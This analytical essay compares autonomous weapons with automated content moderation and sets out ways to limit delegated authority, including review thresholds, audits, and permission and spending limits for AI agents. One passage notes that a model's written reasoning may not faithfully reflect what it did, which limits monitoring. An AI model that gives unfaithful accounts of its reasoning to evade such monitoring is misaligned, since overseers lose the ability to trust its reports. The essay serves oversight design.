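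Arkin argues that a robot could do better than a human soldier at sparing civilians, because it doesn't have to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot an unknown figure at once, while a robot can move closer and risk being hit. It feels no anger or desire for revenge, can combine information from many sensors, and could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he adds that if robots did prove better at this, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

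This argument compares real soldiers with robots that did not yet exist. Arkin's laboratory had tested only a prototype in simulation, and he listed telling combatants from civilians among the problems still to solve. He preferred a moratorium to a ban, wanted such weapons used only in narrow situations, and insisted that a human must always bear responsibility. A system that recognised civilians better than soldiers do could advise a soldier without having the power to fire. That compromise fails when there is no time to consult a human or the enemy has jammed the signal. Sparrow gives both as reasons to expect armies to remove the human.

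Heyns and Arkin disagree most sharply about a case that has not arisen, in which soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and machines would kill eight. Arkin would count two lives saved by using machines, but he would have to explain to the families of the eight dead why no person had judged their relatives' lives. Heyns would want a human to decide, and would have to justify the two additional deaths to the victims' families.

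Arkin's reply does not depend on death, so it also applies to speech, where it is easier to test. A company can give the same posts to people and to a model and count the mistakes, whereas nobody can fight the same battle twice. Meta makes this kind of argument when it claims that its systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people, but it has not published the tests. On hate speech, however, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) concludes that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and also removes more legitimate speech. Hate speech depends heavily on context, so software may still do better than people on spam or copied files.

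Even a system that never made a mistake could distort public debate. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) points out that this happens whenever people discuss some topics in more toxic language than others. Suppose users write 1,000 posts about police violence and 1,000 about taxes, and 20 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second break a rule against abuse. Removing every post that breaks the rule leaves 800 about police violence and 980 about taxes, so the first topic's share falls from 50 to 45 per cent. Human moderators who applied the rule perfectly would cause the same distortion, so this is an objection to the rule, but software makes it more pressing by enforcing the rule on every post.

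### The two decisions side by side

| | Removing a post or account | Attacking a person |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | Usually small; sometimes lost income, a false accusation or a missed warning | Death or injury, often of bystanders too |
| Reversibility | The platform can restore what it has kept, but perhaps too late | None for a death |
| Number affected | Millions of decisions a day, plus the people who would have read the posts | Far fewer, though a target list can contain tens of thousands of names |
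| Time pressure | Usually hours or days; minutes in an emergency | Seconds to days |
| Clarity of the rule | Clear for copies of banned files, vague for satire or "support" for a group | Clear for a uniformed soldier who is fighting, hard to apply to fighters without uniforms or people trying to surrender |
| Adversaries | Spammers, scammers, people who organise false reports | An enemy who hides, uses decoys and jams signals |
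| Chance of appeal | Possible, if the user learns of the decision | None for the dead; relatives may get an inquiry |

The main reasons not to treat a content filter as a weapon are that its mistakes are less severe and easier to reverse. Another is that platforms can be more open than armies. A platform could publish its error rates for each language without much risk, but an army has reasons to hide how it chooses targets, because an enemy would exploit the information.

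The law of war also gives soldiers a safer default than platforms have. Soldiers who doubt whether someone is a civilian must presume so and hold their fire. When a platform leaves a threat online, the person it names can be harmed. According to leaked documents cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Facebook removed only about 5 per cent of hateful content in 2021. On Twitter, removal hardly depended on how severe the hate was, and more visible posts were, if anything, less likely to be removed. Removing less would spare some lawful posts but do more harm to the people under attack.

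Scale and concealment also make decisions about speech more dangerous than the table suggests. Losing holiday photographs, however many, is never as bad as a death, but a filter that misclassifies one side's posts across a whole country can affect who governs it. A family usually knows that a relative has died, even if the army won't say why, but a user whose post reaches fewer people may never notice, and the people who would have read it don't know they missed it.

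Restoration can also come too late to help. Suppose that half of a post's remaining potential readers would see it in each six-hour period. If a platform removes the post immediately and restores it a day later, only a sixteenth of those readers are left, so the post has lost about 94 per cent of its audience. The person who posted it might accept that loss for a recipe. But if the post corrected a lie about where to vote, and the polls closed before it was restored, restoring it would achieve almost nothing, even though the platform would record a successful appeal.

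### Footage of a killing

In August 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of murdering prisoners. The case relied partly on videos of executions that had circulated on social media. That year, YouTube began using new software to find extremist videos and removed thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria. It restored many of them after human rights groups complained.

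A classifier can mistake a witness's video evidence for a fighter's boast, just as it could mistake the man's warning about his cousin for recruitment. Appeals, the usual remedy, work badly here because the witness may have fled, lost the account or died, and nobody tells the investigators and relatives who need the video that it has been removed.

The arguments about killing apply more closely when a platform erases the only footage of a killing than when it imposes an ordinary ban. Sparrow thought relatives were owed an answer about who killed a person and why. Erasing the footage may destroy that answer, even though the platform had no part in the death. The loss is also permanent, whereas a removed post can be restored.

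Execution videos left in public view would spread propaganda and distress the victims' families, but a platform can hide them and keep secure copies, along with the upload times and other details that help investigators check them. The EU's regulation on terrorist content requires platforms to preserve removed material for six months, but war crimes investigations often take years. Longer storage is risky because a government could demand the archive and use it to identify protesters. A court or another independent body should therefore control access.

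### A warning that disappears

On 31 December 2019, the Chinese live-streaming service YY added 45 terms about the illness later named Covid-19 to its list of blocked words, according to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. This censorship was deliberate, and a more accurate filter would have made it more effective. In March 2020, by contrast, a bug in Facebook's spam filter removed legitimate articles about the virus, which Facebook later restored.

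Suppose a woman sees water coming through a dam at noon and posts a warning. A system trained to stop panic removes it as a rumour. The flood reaches the town at three, and a human reviewer restores her post at eight. Nobody at the platform meant to hurt anyone, and its records show a mistake corrected within a day, but people may have drowned because they didn't see the warning. The removal didn't kill them directly, as a missile would, and some might have ignored the post anyway, but it took away a chance to escape that no appeal could give back.

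Requiring human approval for every removal could also get people killed, because a false warning that sends drivers onto a flooded road would stay up until a reviewer acted. It would be better to keep doubtful warnings visible, label them as unconfirmed, and send them at once to staff who can contact the emergency services. The platform should also measure how long each wrongful removal lasted during the emergency, since a count of restored posts doesn't show the harm done while they were down.

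### Which safeguards carry over

The 2013 UN report suggests several conditions for the use of autonomous weapons that platforms could adopt too. One is to assign responsibility in advance. Before switching on a moderation system, a company could name the executive who answers for it and give that person the power to stop it. Another is to record each lethal use and review the footage. Platforms could record every automated decision, examine all the most serious ones, and check a sample of the rest. A third is to limit where and for how long a weapon may operate. A company could similarly let software remove exact copies of banned files but not judge satire, or make a special rule for an emergency expire after a week.

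Requiring human approval before each act is less practical for removing speech than for killing, because there are far more decisions to review. A ten-minute check of each of the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly marked would take about 770 eight-hour shifts, which an army could manage. The same check of the 178 million videos that TikTok's software removed in one quarter would take about 3.7 million shifts. Advance approval can therefore protect people from the gravest penalties for speech, such as a permanent ban, but not from every removal.

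Appeals are much more useful for speech than for weapons. A practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) argued that because automated moderation will make errors, possibly biased ones, "you have to have a good appeals process". Legally requiring procedures may not be enough to improve decisions. Under NetzDG, Germany's former law on online hate speech, Twitter removed no more hate in German than in languages without a comparable law. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* suggests this may be because the law fined platforms for failures of reporting and procedure, not for failing to remove illegal posts.

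A ban suits autonomous weapons better than automated moderation, mainly because people could more easily take over from the machines. If governments banned autonomous weapons that target people, as some propose in the Geneva talks, soldiers could still make those attacks or decide against them. The ban could do serious harm if such weapons would spare more civilians than soldiers do, as Arkin hopes, but it would prevent irreversible mistakes by the machines. If governments banned automated moderation, platforms could not hire enough people to replace it, and users would face far more spam, scams and threats. Narrower bans could still work for speech decisions where an error would be permanent, such as a ban on letting software erase the only copy of possible war crimes evidence.

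## How should limits on delegated authority be set?

An organisation can limit a system's authority by specifying which decisions it may make, how accurate it must be, when a person has to step in, and what it can do through its tools. The main proposals generally call for tighter limits on decisions with severe or irreversible effects than on those with mild effects. Most are voluntary, and much of the evidence for them comes from organisations describing their own practice.

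### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures often give power to bodies that know more than they do, as when the US Congress lets the Environmental Protection Agency set safe levels of air pollution. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on the law that governs such agencies and argues that AI systems raise the same two problems as agencies, since both may know more than their overseers and may pursue different aims. He writes about using AI to help govern AI, but his rules can also apply to content moderation or benefits decisions.

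Caputo argues that it can be sensible to rely on a more expert body, and that constant interference would waste its expertise. He wants authority to be delegated for specific and limited purposes. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its choices, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, may need human design or at least close human instruction and oversight.

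For a platform, an intelligible principle on hate speech would cover quotation, satire and slurs that people use about their own group in enough detail that two careful readers would agree on most posts. That is stricter than American courts require. As of 2025, the Supreme Court had last struck down a law for lacking an intelligible principle in 1935.

Caputo also recommends procedures for overseeing decisions that outsiders can't fully understand. A judge may not know enough chemistry to set a pollution limit, but can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones it invented afterwards. US agencies publish many proposed rules and consider public comments on them. A platform could do the same before changing a moderation prompt, with an exception for emergencies such as a fast-moving scam.

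The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually understand a model's reasons better than anyone understands an official's, partly by monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what a model did. An auditor can test some explanations directly. If a model's stated reason for removing a post is that the caption praised a terrorist group, the auditor can delete the caption and run the model again. If the decision stays the same, it did not depend on the caption.

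Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and reports no test of it. In one of his examples, an AI system proposes how dangerous a model must seem before its developer runs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. His evidence comes from decades of experience with human agencies, and the rules governing those agencies are still changing. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer.

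### High confidence before automation

Under the Santa Clara Principles, which human rights groups and academics launched in 2018 and revised in 2021, companies should use automated processes to remove posts or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of those processes. This requirement applies even if people review the results.

The principles don't specify how much confidence is enough. They call for companies to publish the accuracy of their automated processes, including how it varies by language and kind of content, so that outsiders can judge it. The person who hears an appeal should know the language and context of the post and should not have been involved in the original decision. The user should be able to submit new information.

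A leaked Meta document shows why separate figures for each language matter. According to EFF, a US digital rights group, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. If this means that 77 per cent of the deletions were wrong, the system did not meet any sensible definition of "high confidence" in Arabic and should not have acted alone in that language.

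Twelve major companies, including Meta, Google and Reddit, have endorsed the Santa Clara Principles. They seem to have endorsed the much shorter 2018 version, and doing so did not oblige them to prove compliance. The groups behind the principles say they did not design them as a template for regulation, so enforcement depends on the companies themselves and on public pressure.

### Calculating when a person should decide

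A company can turn "high confidence" into a number by assigning a penalty to each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrongful removal, 3 for a missed violation and 0.5 for a human review. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. Suppose also that the reviewer is always right and that the classifier's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 90 of every 100 posts with a score of 0.90 break the rules.

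Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *F* the cost of a wrongful penalty, *M* the cost of a missed violation and *R* the cost of a review. The expected cost of each choice is:

- leave the post up: *p* × *M*
- remove it automatically: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- send it to a person: *R*

Review is cheaper than leaving the post up when *R* is less than *p* × *M*, which means that *p* is above *R* ÷ *M*. It is cheaper than automatic removal when *R* is less than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means that *p* is below 1 − *R* ÷ *F*. A person should therefore decide when:

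*R* ÷ *M* < *p* < 1 − *R* ÷ *F*

With these costs, the lower limit is 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17, and the upper limit is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.50. The platform leaves up posts that score below 0.17, automatically removes those above 0.50, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

If the penalty is a permanent ban and a wrongful ban costs 20, the lower limit stays at 0.17, but the upper limit rises to 1 − 0.5 ÷ 20, or 0.975. A score of 0.90 is then too low for an automatic ban. If the platform automatically banned 10,000 accounts with that score, 1,000 of the bans would be wrong, at a cost of 20,000. Reviewing all 10,000 accounts would cost 5,000.

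The two limits meet when the cost of review, *R*, equals (*F* × *M*) ÷ (*F* + *M*), which is 0.75 for the removal of a post. Above that cost, the best policy is to review nothing and automatically remove any post above a single threshold of *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), or 0.25.

### When the assumptions fail

Real reviewers make mistakes, which adds to the cost of sending them a case:

cost of review = *R* + *p* × (share of violations missed) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × (share of innocent cases penalised) × *F*

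If a reviewer misses 10 per cent of violations and wrongly penalises 5 per cent of innocent cases, the range in which review is worthwhile for post removals shrinks from 0.17–0.50 to 0.20–0.36. Doubling both error rates leaves only 0.24–0.27.

For bans, the first reviewer's range is 0.41–0.96. The lower limit has more than doubled because each case the platform sends to this reviewer risks a wrongful ban. When the evidence is weak, leaving the account alone is better than asking a careless reviewer to judge the case.

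Scores can also be wrong in ways that an overall check misses. Suppose 10,000 accounts score 0.98 and 9,800 of them deserve a ban, so the score appears perfectly calibrated. But 9,000 of the accounts are in English, where 99 per cent deserve a ban, and 1,000 are in another language, where only 89 per cent do. Automatic bans have an expected cost of 0.2 per account in English and 2.2 in the other language, compared with 0.5 for a review by someone who makes no mistakes. The platform should automate the English bans and have a person decide the others, even though every account has the same score.

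A calibrated score can become unreliable when people change their behaviour. If 10 per cent of posts with a certain score are violations, the expected harm from leaving one up is 0.3, too little to justify review. If a new scam raises the share to 40 per cent, the expected harm rises to 1.2, but the platform won't notice if nobody looks at posts with that score. The platform should have people check a small random sample at every score level, including posts it would normally ignore, and recalculate the limits regularly.

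The estimates of cost and harm are the most doubtful part of the calculation. The company pays for the review, while the user bears most of the harm from a wrongful ban. If the company counts only 2 of the 20 units of harm, perhaps because it loses only some advertising revenue, its upper limit falls from 0.975 to 0.75. At that score, one automatic ban in four is wrong, and the expected harm to the user is 5 units, ten times the cost of a review. The lower limit would still be rational for the company, which is a strong reason not to let it set the limit alone.

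Some people would object to giving such a harm any numerical weight. Adding up harms and benefits lets small benefits to many users outweigh a grave injustice to one person, such as a false public accusation of child abuse. Increasing the weight doesn't fully answer the objection. If a wrongful ban had a weight of 1,000, the upper limit would be 0.9995, and a sufficiently confident model could still ban someone without anyone reading the case. Only a fixed requirement that a person make the decision would prevent this.

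An outright ban on automated decisions works the same way, and the law can make it enforceable. The Dutch court decisions against Uber and X show that judges can apply the EU's restrictions to real cases, at least when someone sues and the company has to explain what its staff did. The main drawback of a ban is losing the machine's help where it decides better than people, as the New York bail simulation suggests it sometimes could.

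### Human review before a permanent ban

The Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on the safety of online platforms, says that platforms should ideally require human review before imposing their most severe penalty, a permanent ban, on "established, human-administered accounts" (Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*). It also says that the account's owner should have a clear right of appeal with a deadline.

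The words "established" and "human-administered" exclude accounts that spammers create in bulk. One person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second. Even 100 a second adds up to 360,000 accounts in an hour, and reviewing each for two minutes would take 1,500 eight-hour shifts. The exclusion also fits the threshold calculation, because an hour-old account with no friends or photographs is worth far less to its owner than one used for 20 years.

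A platform would still have to define "established". Age alone would protect an old account that a spammer bought, and a minimum number of followers would leave out people who use their accounts mainly to talk to family. A new user with a real grievance might also be banned without prior human review. The group wants anyone whose account is disabled to be able to appeal, ideally with human review and a chance to explain the context, which would partly protect that new user.

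The rule might cost less than its opponents expect. YouTube reportedly closed 12 million channels in 2025. If 5 per cent of them were established and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take 100,000 hours a year, which fewer than 60 full-time staff could cover. The real share of established channels is unknown, and difficult cases would take longer, but a large company could afford several times that many staff.

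Delay does more harm when an account is threatening someone. Skeadas and colleagues suggest that platforms consider temporary restrictions during the review, weighing the rights of and risks to everyone involved. They also want platforms to remove individual posts first, then try time-outs or limits on features such as livestreaming and advertising, before banning an account permanently. Journalists' and activists' accounts would get priority for human review.

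Skeadas and colleagues say there is strong evidence that removing posts makes people less likely to break the rules again, but they accept that some users will persist. In the Oversight Board's first account case, ten restrictions on live broadcasting had not stopped the account's owner from breaking the rules. They don't cite a trial of compulsory human review before bans, so its effect on the number of wrongful bans is unknown. Platforms would have to enforce a review requirement on themselves unless a legislature made it law.

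### Controls for an agent that can act

A classifier's threshold offers little protection once a system can reset passwords, send money or delete files. IMDA's framework, which gives the most complete practical guidance on such agents, distinguishes what an agent can reach through its tools from how freely it can choose its next step. An organisation can limit either. An agent that can only read public documents may be safe even with wide discretion, but a fixed procedure may still be dangerous if it includes deleting accounts.

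A platform that uses an agent to help people recover hacked accounts should give it access only to the case it is handling and the tools it needs, a rule called least privilege. The agent might be able to lock an account but not erase it. IMDA recommends building such limits into the software rather than writing them in a prompt. Without a delete tool, the agent can't erase an account even if it misreads its instructions.

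Permissions also need to shrink when one agent passes work to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the second agent gets only the permissions that the first agent holds and the second agent's role also allows. If the first can read cases and issue refunds, and the second's role allows it to read cases and send emails, the second can only read cases. The infrastructure calculates these permissions, so neither agent can grant itself more.

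An organisation should check permissions before each action, not just when it installs the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An intruder who later gets into a minor tool can use the agent's powers to change contracts and approve payments.

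Spending and volume limits are needed because small actions add up. Suppose the recovery agent can also refund fraudulent charges and needs approval for any refund above $100. A fault could make it issue 500 refunds of $99, or $49,500 in total, without approval. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop it after 20. *Bounded Agents* proposes ceilings that the agent cannot change, including ceilings on the total impact of its actions, the number of irreversible effects and the computing cost.

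A limit on the total an AI agent can pay is not always enough. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each run, the company sets a maximum for the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and hardware blocks any action beyond the agent's authority. The maximum alone would not stop the agent from paying the right total to the wrong people. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends lists of approved recipients as well as spending caps and time limits. Software can't enforce a rule like "only fair refunds" as exactly as it can enforce "no more than $100", and the paper points out that judgements about meaning need other controls, such as referral to a person.

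Delaying an action gives people time to stop it. The recovery agent could wait 24 hours before completing a password reset and notify the owner through the contact details already on file. This might have helped some victims of the attack on Meta's account recovery service. It would also make genuine owners wait while a hacker held their accounts, so the platform should lock those accounts in the meantime. A volume limit might not have caught the attack, because about 20,000 hijacked accounts over six weeks is fewer than 500 a day, which could be a small share of Meta's normal traffic.

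An agent should choose reversible actions whenever possible. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, also accounts for how serious a failure would be and how easily someone could check the result. An agent can test code it writes, for example, but nobody can quickly verify its judgement that a user is dangerous. The framework is conceptual, and *AESP* (2026), which proposes a payment system for AI agents, notes that the framework leaves implementation to later work.

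IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions. It also suggests tracking how quickly supervisors respond and how often they reject requests, to catch those who approve by reflex. Tencent's coding agent can read files without approval but needs it to make edits or run commands, which reduces the number of requests.

The organisation should also keep logs that nobody can delete, recording what the agent did, which instructions it was following, which tools it used and who approved each important step. IMDA wants every agent to have its own identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A named person should also be on duty at all hours, because naming a department doesn't ensure that someone will be available to respond. The logs may contain users' private messages, so the organisation should restrict who can read them.

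The person on duty must be able to suspend the agent without asking its supplier or closing the user's account. In *Delegation Rights* (2026), withdrawing an agent's authority also cancels its login credentials and stops any pending actions. IMDA adds that the system should refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it. This makes suspension safer, but the organisation still needs employees who know how to do the work by hand.

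The five countries' agencies would give agents much less authority than IMDA would. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies also want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Under that advice, an agent probably shouldn't recover people's accounts at all. IMDA would be more likely to allow it, with suitable limits and approvals.

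The stricter position is easier to defend for payments, deletions and medical records than for account recovery. Meta credits its support agents with helping more users recover hacked accounts, and stricter limits would lose some of that benefit. Much of it would remain if an agent could lock an account and collect evidence, but a person had to decide whether to hand over control of the account in doubtful cases.

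Most of the evidence for these controls is weak. The companies in IMDA's case studies describe their own systems and report savings, but they rarely give error rates or compare results with and without the controls. A trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies is more informative. They tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. The trial shows that testing can reveal a fault before a wider launch, but it doesn't show how many faults testing misses.

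### Widening authority in stages

An organisation can expand an agent's authority in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July that organisations should start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before they expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. Meta has similarly promised to make wider use of AI in moderation conditional on better test results, but it judges those results itself.

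GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced AI coding assistants in stages. In October 2025, it gave two assistants to its own employees, for use on less sensitive systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. During the first stage, GovTech found network problems and learned that constant approval requests tired users. In response, it let the assistants run some commands without approval inside a sealed-off environment. This account comes from GovTech and does not give the number of harmful mistakes the staged approach prevented.

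The software company Dayos sets different levels of authority for different tasks. Before launching an agent for internal IT requests, it scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes, although Dayos may later let it do some of that work.

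Dayos treats a password reset as low in severity and fully reversible, yet wrongful password resets caused Meta's breach. A reset could reasonably be low-risk within a company, which knows its own employees, but high-risk at Meta, where anyone in the world can ask for help. An organisation therefore can't safely copy another's list of low-risk tasks without considering who will use the system.

The amount of testing needed before each stage depends on how rare a serious mistake must be. If an agent makes one in every 100 actions on average, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 actions without one. A clean record of 300 actions is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean actions. Staging can reveal common faults after relatively few actions, but it provides little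 evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. It also provides little evidence about new tasks, since a year of harmless password resets gives almost no indication of how an agent would handle bans.

If an AI system gets a new model, starts working in a new language or has a sudden rise in overturned decisions, it should return to an earlier stage with less authority until someone has tested it again. The organisation should set these conditions before launch, because it will be reluctant to give up the savings once it has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

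### Audits and enforcement

An outside audit can show whether a company keeps to the limits it has announced. The Santa Clara Principles only encourage companies to open their systems to periodic external audits, while the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. EFF wants companies to audit their automated systems regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and to audit their suppliers. It also warns lawmakers against mandating automated moderation or dictating design choices that favour particular views.

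Auditors need to choose their own samples, so that the company can't steer them to easy cases, and have outsiders judge the sampled cases. They also need access to private posts and accounts, so the law has to restrict what they can keep. A company that picks and pays its auditor can favour a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself.

Public audits can uncover serious faults. Michigan's state auditor found them at the unemployment agency, but only after the agency had penalised many people. An audit limits a system's authority only if someone can suspend the system when it fails.

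| Limit | Main cost | Who would enforce it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mandate, reasons and public comment (Caputo) | Slower changes to rules | Courts or a regulator; otherwise the organisation itself | Long use with human agencies; no test with AI |
| High confidence before automation (Santa Clara Principles) | Testing each language and rule; less automation where results are poor | The companies | Endorsements, but no measured fall in errors |
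| Human review before permanent bans (Skeadas and colleagues) | Reviewers' time, and delay in dangerous cases | The platform, unless a law requires it | No trial of the rule; some evidence for milder penalties |
| Outright prohibition | Losing the machine's help where it does better | Courts and regulators; governments for weapons | Rulings against Uber and X |
| Outside audit | Fees and access to private data | A regulator or public auditor | Faults found in Michigan, after the harm |
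| Authority in stages | Delayed savings and long tests | The organisation using the system | GovTech's own account |
| Permission and spending limits for agents (IMDA) | Engineering work and slower service | Software blocks the action; the organisation sets the limits | Company case studies; prevented harm rarely measured |

Singapore's framework is also voluntary, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. The organisation that would enforce many of these limits also saves money by relaxing them. A law could set minimum safeguards for the most severe penalties, such as human review before a permanent ban on an established account, and leave companies free to experiment with how they handle spam.

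Regulators could also require a platform to publish how heavily it weighs a wrongful ban, a missed threat and a human review, along with its error rates in each language. Users could then see whether the platform treated losing an account as 20 times as bad as having a post removed, or only twice as bad, and challenge that judgment. Spammers would gain little from this disclosure if the exact thresholds stayed secret.
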